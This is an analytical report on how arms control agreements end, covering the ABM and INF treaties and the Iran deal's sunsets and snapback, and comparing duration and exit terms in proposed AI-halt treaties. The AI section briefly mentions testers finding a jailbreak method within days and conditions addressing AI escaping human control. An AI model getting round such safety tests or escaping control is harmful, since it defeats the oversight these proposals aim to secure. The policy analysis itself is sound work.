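In December 2017 the Trump administration adopted a plan of diplomatic, military and economic pressure to bring Russia back into compliance with the INF Treaty. On 20 October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which surprised many observers, according to the Congressional Research Service. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its participation and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its participation the same day. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States would reconsider if Russia returned to compliance within the six months. The treaty ended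 on 2 August.

Putin then said that Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region unless the United States did so first. NATO gave this moratorium little weight because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik. On 4 August 2025 its foreign ministry announced Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium, citing American launchers in the Philippines and elsewhere.

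In 2025 Russia gave up a voluntary promise that had no inspections and no notice period. A note to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It describes this as Russia ceasing to abide by the INF Treaty, but the treaty had ended six years earlier.

### Two reasons for leaving

By 2001 neither party was accusing the other of a serious breach of the ABM Treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar was gone, and the United States objected to the treaty's limits because they were working as the negotiators had intended. Its complaint about the INF Treaty was different, as it argued that it alone was observing the ban. Ending the ABM Treaty therefore lifted a working restraint on both sides. If the American charge was true, withdrawal from the INF Treaty mainly freed the United States.

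A treaty needs different protections against withdrawal and against disputed violations. A longer notice period, or a requirement that the legislature approve any exit, might have delayed Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Neither would have helped with the INF dispute over the 9M729, because the parties needed a way to establish the missile's range. The INF Treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, before the disputed tests. Those inspections covered declared missile sites, so continuing them might not have revealed the new missile, but it would have kept inspectors and officials from both sides in regular contact.

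The United States also had mixed motives in 2019. Trump said in October 2018 that it would develop the banned missiles unless both Russia and China agreed not to. If he meant this, Russian compliance alone would not have saved the treaty, and the United States left partly to escape a limit, as in 2001.

### Would a fixed term have done better?

We can work out when the ABM and INF treaties would have expired under different fixed terms and look at what the parties were doing at those times, although we can't test how end dates would have changed the outcome.

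| Treaty | Hypothetical term | End date | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 5 years | October 1977 | Both parties satisfied |
| ABM | 15 years | October 1987 | Dispute over Krasnoyarsk; Reagan planning defences in space |
| ABM | 25 years | October 1997 | One week after the New York package |
| ABM | 30 years | October 2002 | Four months after the actual end |
| INF | 15 years | June 2003 | No public dispute |
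| INF | 25 years | June 2013 | United States raising the 9M729 with Russia |
| INF | 30 years | June 2018 | Four months before Trump's announcement |

An end date could have given the parties reason to renegotiate earlier and more seriously. Because the ABM Treaty was permanent, Russia could keep its limits by rejecting every amendment, and the Clinton administration could put off a fight with the Senate. A government that refused to bargain at the five-yearly reviews faced no penalty. If the treaty had been about to lapse in 1997, Moscow would have had more reason to accept a small American missile defence in return for keeping the other limits.

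For the INF Treaty, an expiry date in the 2000s might have brought Russia's dissatisfaction into the open. Putin complained publicly in 2007 that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests, since several of its neighbours had missiles of the kind the treaty banned. If the American account is right, Russia decided to cheat quietly instead of withdrawing. That would fit Koremenos's argument that a state may keep a shorter promise more faithfully because it can see a legitimate way out. If the treaty had come up for renewal in 2003 or 2008, the two governments might have agreed on higher limits in Asia, for instance, while keeping the ban in Europe.

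The same dates could have ended both treaties sooner. With a 15-year term, the ABM Treaty would have needed an extension in October 1987, when Reagan had a Soviet violation to point to and a defence programme he wanted to free from limits. He might well have declined, and the treaty would have ended 15 years earlier than it did. Because the treaty was permanent, he would have had to withdraw from it openly. He did not, and the Soviet Union gave up the radar two years later. An extension in 1997 would probably have needed the support of a Senate already hostile to the New York package.

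An early lapse would have done less damage to the INF Treaty. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and expiry in 2003 would not have brought them back. But each country could then have begun building new ones without withdrawing or cheating.

A fixed term might also have changed nothing. Bush was determined to build defences that Russia would not accept, and he would have left when the term ended or used the withdrawal clause before then. A 30-year term would have ended the ABM Treaty four months later than Bush did, and the INF Treaty 14 months earlier than Trump did. The case for an end date is strongest for the INF Treaty in the 2000s, when Russia was unhappy but the two countries were still negotiating, and weakest for the ABM Treaty in the 1980s, when permanence kept a useful limit in force during a bad period.

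### Open Skies and the mine convention

Other permanent treaties have lost members without ending. The Open Skies Treaty, which entered into force in 2002, lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, arguing that America's allies might pass photographs of Russia to Washington. More than 30 states remain in the treaty, but it no longer covers the United States or Russia, whose forces were of most interest to the other members.

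No state withdrew from the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed how Russia's neighbours judged their security. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Russia had never joined, so these governments had given up a weapon that their likely enemy kept. About 160 states remain parties.

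The mine convention requires six months' notice and, like the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, keeps a state bound if it is in an armed conflict when the notice period ends. A Ukrainian withdrawal therefore could not take effect during the war. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension. The wartime rule is meant to keep the ban in place when states are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears a war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as the five withdrawing states did.

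### Permanent treaties that nobody has left

These exits are well known because they made news. A list of them says little about how long permanent treaties usually last, as it leaves out every treaty that simply continued. No party has withdrawn from any of the following, none of which has an end date:

- the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963;
- the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit;
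- the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans them on the ocean floor;
- the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972;
- the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 parties.

In Helfer's count of multilateral agreements of all kinds, only about 3.5 per cent had lost even one member.

Factors other than the duration clause also help explain why some treaties survived. Few governments have wanted to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so the ban on doing so has faced little strain, while the ABM and INF treaties limited weapons that powerful states came to want. The surviving treaties also have many parties, so one party's withdrawal would not have ended them as it ended the ABM and INF treaties.

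A state can also violate a treaty without leaving it, so counting withdrawals misses some violations. The Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Although the ABM and INF treaties ended, each stayed in force for about 30 years, roughly twice as long as START I or New START, which lasted 15 years each. Together, those two fixed-term treaties also provided about 30 years of limits, but only because the parties negotiated a successor to START I and agreed to extend New START two days before it would have expired.

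## Can a restriction end on a condition instead of a date?

To set an end date, governments must guess years ahead when a restriction will no longer be needed. They could instead agree on a termination condition, which would end the restriction whenever it was met, but they have rarely done so. Finke surveyed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, looking for precedents for ending limits on AI, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most only cover what happens if a state wants to leave early.

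START I, one of the surveyed treaties, is a partial exception because it would have ended early if a later treaty had replaced it. But a replacement clause doesn't set a condition for when the parties can do without limits. The nearest precedent for such a condition is the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which used one for part of its timetable.

### The timetable of the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) was a political commitment, not a treaty. The UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which set binding rules for all states on sanctions and trade with Iran.

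The restrictions had two starting dates, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*. The UN measures ran from Adoption Day, 18 October 2015, and the limits on Iran from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps.

| End date | Set by | What would end or change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Five years, or the Broader Conclusion if earlier | UN controls on conventional arms |
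| October 2023 (Transition Day) | Eight years, or the Broader Conclusion if earlier | UN controls on missile technology; UN asset freezes; more American and European sanctions |
| October 2025 | Ten years | Resolution 2231 itself |
| January 2026 | Ten years | Cap of 5,060 working centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium |
| January 2031 | 15 years | Caps on enrichment (3.67 per cent) and on the uranium stockpile (300 kg) |
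| January 2036 | 20 years | Surveillance of centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |
| None | – | Promise never to seek nuclear weapons; ban on work that could contribute to a nuclear explosive |

The Broader Conclusion is an IAEA finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities. In the Iran deal, this finding could bring forward the end of restrictions that other states applied to Iran, but not the end of Iran's limits on enrichment, such as its caps on centrifuges and uranium. EEAS's *Annex V*, the deal's implementation plan, lists the steps due on Transition Day, which the finding could trigger early. The EU and the United States would lift or seek to lift more sanctions, and Iran would seek to ratify the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

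An early Broader Conclusion would also have relaxed the rule that states needed the Security Council's approval for each sale of certain nuclear goods to Iran. They would instead have had to give only ten working days' notice.

### Who would judge, and why the date came first

The IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, would decide whether Iran had met the condition. The director general would then report the conclusion to the agency's board and the Security Council. Governments could not veto the conclusion because it did not require their vote.

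The test was also already established. According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, a country must have both an ordinary inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Inspectors must then find no sign that it has diverted declared material, misused declared sites or hidden any material or activities. At the end of 2021, 72 countries met this test, according to the website Hiroshima for Peace.

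The agency repeats the assessment every year and can change its answer. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) records that the agency could no longer draw the Broader Conclusion for one country, which the report does not name. Under the Iran deal, the UN controls would have ended once the agency had reported a Broader Conclusion, and a worse finding a year later would not have automatically brought them back.

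Governments had disagreed about using this test. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) recounts that in 2013 some officials wanted to make the Broader Conclusion an absolute requirement for lifting the last sanctions. Others thought Iran had so much to explain about its past that the agency could never reach that conclusion, and that insisting on it would prevent a deal. The negotiators compromised by adding the eight-year date.

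Under that compromise, the condition could only shorten the restriction. If Iran had satisfied the inspectors in year five, the missile controls would have ended then, and if it never did, they would still have ended in year eight. A rule of "whichever is later" would have kept the controls for at least eight years, and longer if Iran still hadn't satisfied the inspectors. That rule would have given Iran more reason to cooperate, but if the doubters were right, Iran would also have faced controls with no end and might not have signed.

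The date arrived before the condition was met. An IAEA (2025) report records that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol on 23 February 2021. From then on, Iran could not meet the condition. It had also failed to explain man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites. In June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that until Iran resolved these questions he could not give assurance that its programme was exclusively peaceful, according to UN News (2025).

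The UN controls on missiles therefore lapsed on 18 October 2023, when Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. *A Necessary Transition to Sanctions Convergence* (Caves and Lincy, 2023) notes that an asset freeze on 84 people and organisations lapsed the same day. Keeping these restrictions would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

The European parties kept their own sanctions anyway. France, Germany and the United Kingdom's *Iran/JCPoA* (14 September 2023) justified this by citing Iran's breaches since 2019. The Europeans relied on a clause that let a party stop performing its commitments if the deal's dispute procedure had not resolved a serious complaint. The procedure was limited to about 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend it. The Europeans had started it in January 2020, and the matter was still unresolved in October 2023, according to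 the EEAS's *Dispute Resolution Mechanism (DRM)*.

### The quarrel over the sunsets

Critics of the deal called its end dates "sunsets" and said they gave Iran a path to a bomb on a known schedule. In March 2015, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress that the emerging agreement would pave Iran's way to nuclear weapons. From 2031, Iran could have enriched any amount of uranium to any level while complying with the deal. It would then have needed very little time to make the material for a weapon.

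Some critics distrusted the condition as well. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research group opposed to the deal, warned in *Legitimizing Iran's Nuclear Program with a Broader Conclusion* (2016) that the IAEA might reach its finding in under four years. A second FDD memo (2017) pointed out that this would end the UN arms embargo and missile restrictions early, and that Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, had promised to get the remaining sanctions lifted within four years. But Iran's enrichment caps would have stayed in place after an early finding.

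Defenders answered that the most important commitments had no end date. Iran promised never to seek nuclear weapons, and ordinary IAEA inspections would continue as long as it belonged to the NPT. The Additional Protocol would also have become permanent once Iran ratified it.

The critics were right that these permanent commitments could not replace the extra time the caps provided. Inspections can reveal that a country has started making material for a bomb, but the size of its stockpile and the number of its centrifuges determine how long other governments have to respond. American officials estimated that the caps lengthened this time from two or three months to about a year.

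The defenders also argued that Iran would not have accepted a deal without dates. Under the agreement, the limits would give way to a commercial nuclear programme, and other states would eventually treat Iran like any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT. Permanent caps would have denied Iran much of what it was bargaining for. Nobody can prove that a tougher deal was impossible, but the defenders get some support from the talks held between April 2021 and August 2022, when the parties and the United States could not agree even to restore the 2015 deal.

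### The American exit

President Trump sided with the critics and demanded in January 2018 that the limits on Iran's programme have no end date. American and European officials then tried to negotiate a supplementary agreement, but they could not agree on the sunsets. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving the deal and called its sunset provisions unacceptable. He also objected to its inspection rules and its failure to address Iran's missiles.

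When Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018, the first major cap on enrichment still had more than seven years to run, and the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Because the JCPOA was not a treaty, Trump did not need to give notice or cite extraordinary events. The United States restored its sanctions in two stages by that November.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019. Those caps were meant to last 15 years but held for about three and a half. The US withdrawal also took away much of Iran's reward for meeting the condition, because American sanctions hurt its economy most. The failure to reach a Broader Conclusion by 2023 is therefore weak evidence against using such a condition in an agreement that its parties keep.

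### How a deadline worked in 2025

Resolution 2231 also let the parties restore UN sanctions through a procedure known as "snapback". Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council that another party was significantly failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again.

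This reversed the usual effect of the veto, which lets a permanent member block new sanctions. Under snapback, a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution that would keep them lifted, and no ally of Iran could stop their return.

The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, shortly before the UN arms embargo was due to end. Most Council members replied that the United States had left the deal two years earlier, and they treated its notice as having no effect.

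The power to restore sanctions was due to end with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, and a state that wanted to use it had to start the process by about 18 September. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had waited more than five years after their first formal complaint. They gave notice on 28 August, according to a statement by the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs.

The Europeans had offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. They did not think Iran had done enough. On 19 September the Council voted against keeping the sanctions lifted, and a week later it rejected a Russian and Chinese draft to extend Resolution 2231 for six months. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* dates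 the return of the sanctions to 27 September, three weeks before the power to restore them would have ended.

The Europeans also had new reasons to act. In June 2025 the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, and Iran had cut back cooperation after the Israeli and American attacks. But their offer to postpone the deadline suggests they would have waited longer if they could have done so without losing the option. A deadline for imposing a penalty can make the threat more believable as the date approaches, but it also pushes governments to carry it out when they might have preferred to keep bargaining.

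### Are the old sanctions in force?

Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned. Russia's representative argued in March 2026 that the United States and the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by violating the deal themselves. China's representative blamed the crisis on the American exit. Iran makes a similar argument about the Europeans and adds that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions expired on 18 October 2025, according to Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC*.

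France, the United Kingdom and the United States reply that snapback took effect before the end date, as Guinee360's *Nucléaire iranien* (2026) explains. Paragraph 9 of the resolution supports them on this point, because it cancels the ten-year expiry if the old sanctions have come back. The expiry date therefore cannot settle the dispute, since whether the resolution ended on that date depends on whether snapback was valid.

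The text of the resolution seems to favor the Europeans on whether they were entitled to start the process. It requires only that a participating state "believes" there has been significant non-performance, and it doesn't say that the complaining state must have kept its own commitments. The Europeans were still in the deal, unlike the United States in 2020. But they had kept sanctions that they were due to lift in 2023, and the resolution names nobody to decide whether they lost their right to complain by doing so.

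The Security Council has acted as if the sanctions are back, but it can't fully implement them. In both March and September 2026 it voted 11 to 2 to hold meetings on them, with Russia and China opposed. The IAEA's board has asked for reports under the restored resolutions (IAEA, 2026). But in March the United States complained that Russia and China were blocking the appointment of a sanctions committee chair. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions (Press TV, *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council*, 2026). Mehr News reported a vote of 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

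Under snapback, a veto could not stop the sanctions from returning, but it could still block the work of enforcing them. Governments that never accepted the trigger can also decline to apply the sanctions at home. Iran has responded to the pressure by threatening to leave the NPT.

### Conditions in Soviet-American agreements

A much older condition tied the ABM Treaty to limits on offensive weapons. On 9 May 1972, before the treaty was signed, the American delegation formally stated that if the two countries did not agree on "more complete" limits on those weapons within five years, American supreme interests could be in danger, and that this would be a basis for withdrawing from the treaty.

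The five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002 and gave other reasons for leaving.

The United States made the statement as a warning, and the Soviet Union had not agreed to it. It added little legally, because the treaty's supreme interests clause already let each side judge its own reasons for leaving. It may have put some pressure on Soviet negotiators, but the United States never had to decide whether any particular agreement was complete enough. The missed deadline only gave the United States a reason to leave, and by then both governments wanted to keep the treaty.

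Replacement clauses, such as those in SALT I, START I, the Moscow Treaty and New START, have a simpler test because the parties themselves decide when to replace the old agreement, by bringing a later one into force. If they don't, the old limits last until their end date. Of these four agreements, only the Moscow Treaty was replaced this way, and the other three expired with no successor in force.

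The INF Treaty's right to ask for open roofs at missile shelters had both such a condition and a three-year limit. It ended when the three years ran out on 1 June 1991, two months before the two presidents signed START I.

### What a usable condition needs

| Provision | Condition | Who decides | If the condition is not met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal, Transition Day | Broader Conclusion | IAEA secretariat | Restrictions end after eight years | Date came first |
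| American statement on the ABM Treaty, 1972 | No fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years | United States | No added reason to withdraw | Condition met; United States stayed |
| INF Treaty, open roofs | Strategic arms treaty in force | The two parties | Right ends after three years | Date came first |
| Moscow Treaty, replacement | Later agreement in force | The two parties | Treaty ends in December 2012 | Replaced in February 2011 |
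| New START, replacement | Later agreement in force | The two parties | Treaty ends on its expiry date | Expired in February 2026 |

Someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, and the parties need to agree on who that is before they know the outcome. The Iran deal handled this well for the Broader Conclusion by relying on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already made the same finding for dozens of countries. But it handled snapback badly, because each government could judge another's conduct and no one could rule on whether the complaint was valid.

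The judge also needs a test that the parties can verify. Finke points out that a condition that captures the real danger is often hard to check, and an easier one may miss it. The parties can easily tell whether a replacement treaty is in force, but its entry into force is weak evidence that the world is safer. The Broader Conclusion came closer to the purpose of the Iran deal. It covered what Iran was doing with its nuclear material, whereas the critics were worried about what a later Iranian government might do with a larger programme.

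Inspectors can apply such a test only if they have access, which the inspected state can refuse. The rule therefore has to settle whether the restriction ends or continues when the test can't be applied. The missile controls were going to end in 2023 whatever Iran did, so Iran could cut back inspections without prolonging the controls. If the controls had continued until the IAEA was satisfied, refusing access would have kept them in place.

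If the restriction continues by default, a party that benefits from it may try to keep the judge from ever reaching a decision by disputing the evidence, withholding money or demanding further studies. A state that expects this will be reluctant to sign, as some officials expected Iran to be in 2013.

Negotiators could limit both dangers by extending the restriction for short periods while whoever judges the condition is undecided, and having the parties vote at the end of each period on whether to end it. For example, the missile controls could have been set to last eight years and then continue two years at a time, unless the IAEA was satisfied or a majority of the deal's parties voted to end them. Iran could not then have escaped the controls simply by waiting, and no single government could have kept them in force forever.

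## What terms have been proposed for a treaty restricting AI?

Three proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development set out how the limits would end and how a state could leave. They are a draft treaty from 2023, a longer draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published in November 2025, and Finke's 2026 recommendation. Several other proposals give only a target date or a condition. All of these proposals come from researchers and campaigners rather than governments.

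The three detailed proposals all cap the amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, that developers may use to train an AI system. Systems trained with more computation are generally more capable, and large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

Even an unchanged cap weakens over time, because developers learn to do more with the same computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the report that contains MIRI's draft, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap in five years would match one 243 times as large today. The parties to a long agreement therefore have to lower the cap, restrict research into better methods, or accept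 a weaker limit.

### The 2023 draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would ban AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train and, separately, AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of tasks. The draft has no duration clause. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the cap, which Miotti expects them to lower as methods improve.

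An international agency could lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build such AI safely. The treaty would need only two ratifications to take effect, and the agency would not exist at that point because the parties would only have promised to negotiate one. The agency would also do its own research on powerful AI, so it would be judging its own readiness. It could not lift the separate ban on human-level AI, so the parties would apparently have to change the treaty before anyone could build what the agency had found to be safe.

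A state could leave under the usual supreme interests clause, with six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events.

### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Companies already train models above the ban's limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Owners could keep running existing AI models there. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

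MIRI's *Summary* describes an agreement governed by the unanimous consent of an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China. A technical body would monitor compliance and could update many definitions, subject to the Council's veto. All parties could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council's members agreed on it. The United States and China could therefore end the halt for all parties, but only if both agreed.

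Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent and say that treaties commonly lack expiry dates. That is true of many arms control treaties with a large membership, but most treaties overall have a fixed term.

Scher and colleagues leave the end open mainly because of uncertainty about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Experts disagree about how hard this is. Scher and colleagues think a pause of five years, for example, might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Governments would also need years to deal with other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. An agreement designed for a long halt would still allow a short one if leaders later decided that was enough.

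Some researchers expect a short pause to be enough because AI systems could do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have a track record, over several years, of solving the problems they take on;
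- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist against misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

The accompanying report suggests that leaders could add conditions on unemployment, the concentration of power or international stability. Article XV does not mention these conditions, so the Council could lift the limits even if none were met, or keep the limits even if all were.

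### How much of a right to leave remains?

Article XV contains the supreme interests clause but, unlike the NPT, does not require the withdrawing state to name the extraordinary events. It requires 12 months' notice, which Scher and colleagues compare with the one year in the Outer Space Treaty and the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others ensure it will be unable to develop dangerous AI. It must either hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a custodian that the Council approves or disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond any they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses.

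A state that has left the agreement remains exposed to what the draft calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is working towards superintelligence, a party may act to stop it. The party should normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. It does not need the Council's permission, but the Council reviews the action afterwards.

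A state that left and followed these rules would be worse off in AI than one that stayed, because members could still run existing models on large clusters and it could not. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, it was free to build the defences it wanted. A state that withdrew from MIRI's agreement would be free from inspections and the legal ban on research, but it would have no large clusters left to train on, and trying to replace them could provoke an attack.

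The clause would also be of little use to a state that suspected a rival of cheating. A state can leave a nuclear treaty and match what its rival has built, but under this treaty it would have to give up its own chips before leaving. Its remedies would be a complaint to the Council, a request for an inspection or a Protective Action.

Scher and colleagues want these barriers because one country's departure could lead others to follow and restart the race. They admit that barriers are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

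The barriers are weakest against the two most important members. The Council acts by consensus, so a departing American or Chinese government would have a say over who received its chips. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, which makes a threat to bomb their data centres less believable. Scher and colleagues list stronger devices that their draft leaves out:

- switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters;
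- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences;
- data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the equipment if its owner withdrew.

With any of these, the other parties would depend less on the departing state's cooperation.

### Plan A and the dispute over an exit plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a rival plan in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of letting companies build it in 2030. Its authors call the course they recommend Plan A. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

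The AI 2040 plan, which Semafor described as a temporary pause in frontier research, would also regulate training after the pause. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial digest that quotes the scenario at length, both countries would declare their computing power and stop all new training runs while they negotiated. Training would then resume under rules requiring companies to publish their algorithms and open their models to outside examination. If one country objected to something it saw, the two would discuss it and might agree to ban it. Even with these restrictions, the scenario has only 8 per cent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

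The AI Futures Project prefers this to a complete halt partly because it thinks even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse "within a decade or so", and that the race would then resume in worse conditions. As evidence that treaties can't last forever, it cites the START treaties, which it says fell apart after thirty years. But START I and New START both expired, so they are better evidence about fixed-term treaties than about an agreement with no end date, such as the one MIRI proposes.

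Plan A also prepares for the deal's collapse. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China would build its in Canada, within reach of American forces. If the deal collapsed, each country would be expected to destroy its own equipment before its rival could capture it. Larsen accepts that the new data centres would speed up a renewed race if they survived.

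In online discussions, supporters of Plan A have objected that MIRI's draft has no exit plan. Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a governing body with the power to change the rules. Once developers can produce a credible safety case (a structured argument that a particular system is safe), that body can judge it and let development resume. They think anything more specific would be guesswork today, and that better-informed people should decide later. They also doubt that Plan A has more of an exit plan.

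The reply is correct that the Council can raise the cap or end the agreement whenever its members agree. But the draft provides no test for when they should do so and no independent judge, and neither member has to explain a refusal. Plan A is not much more definite about its last step, since people would hand control to AI systems once they were certain the systems were aligned.

The critics' other, more damaging argument is that a ban on AI research would also slow alignment research, because researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models. MIRI's first condition requires a record of success over several years, and during the halt researchers could build that record only on existing models or models below the cap. But Scher and colleagues themselves expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more advanced systems, so a good record on weaker models might not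 persuade anyone that it was safe to resume development.

Defenders answer that researchers could ask the governing body for more computing power when an experiment needed it. The draft allows the technical body to authorise some specialised training runs, including for narrow safety purposes. The body's willingness to authorise such runs would affect how quickly researchers could gather the evidence needed to end a halt.

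### Finke's five years

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement to cap training, that some non-members could still develop advanced AI, and that no member can switch off another's chips. He distinguishes conditions that end an agreement from "relaxation conditions", which only raise the cap. He expects governments to raise it in steps.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it is met only when the risks have been dealt with, even if companies or governments try to manipulate the result. It is verifiable if the parties can tell clearly whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. The fourth criterion, precedent, is how similar conditions worked in earlier agreements. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that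 governments willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

| Way of relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
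| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leave the conditions for later | – | – | High | Medium |

The scores are one researcher's judgements and are not entirely consistent. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table.

A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability because anyone can check whether the date has passed, but low on accuracy because the date may arrive while the risks remain. Finke adds that developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand, and that lobbyists would know when to press governments over renewal.

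Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one case Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. The system would have met a condition for relaxing restrictions based on the first test, even though it failed the second.

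He recommends a fixed term of five years to allow time for writing a better condition. During that period, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties accepted these conditions, the organisation would judge when they had been met. If not, the parties could agree to another two years or end the agreement.

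Finke does not specify what happens if the parties agree on neither, but he writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so the limits would presumably lapse. He also does not say whether the parties could extend it more than once. He suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity looked too difficult. Because his plan caps only computation, the 243-fold loosening described above could happen before the parties agreed to relax anything, although the cap might itself slow the discovery of better methods.

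A party could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred. Finke derives this figure from a scenario in which a non-member obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier data centre took about four. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the cap by the time the non-member's centre opened.

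The rival would still have to train its system, which gives the member some extra time, but even four months might be too long if the member noticed the construction late. Finke notes that the right figure would change if building became faster or if members could reliably monitor chips elsewhere. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study he cites.

Finke proposes a short notice period for withdrawal so that a departing state can stay ahead of an outsider. MIRI proposes a long one so that the other members can take away the departing state's means of building advanced AI, and it relies on sanctions and force to stop outsiders. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, although Japan ended that treaty by giving notice.

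He also mentions that governments could avoid relaxation conditions by directly banning dangerous AI abilities, such as self-copying without human help, and leaving everything else unrestricted. No one has yet defined such abilities precisely enough to stop developers from getting around the ban.

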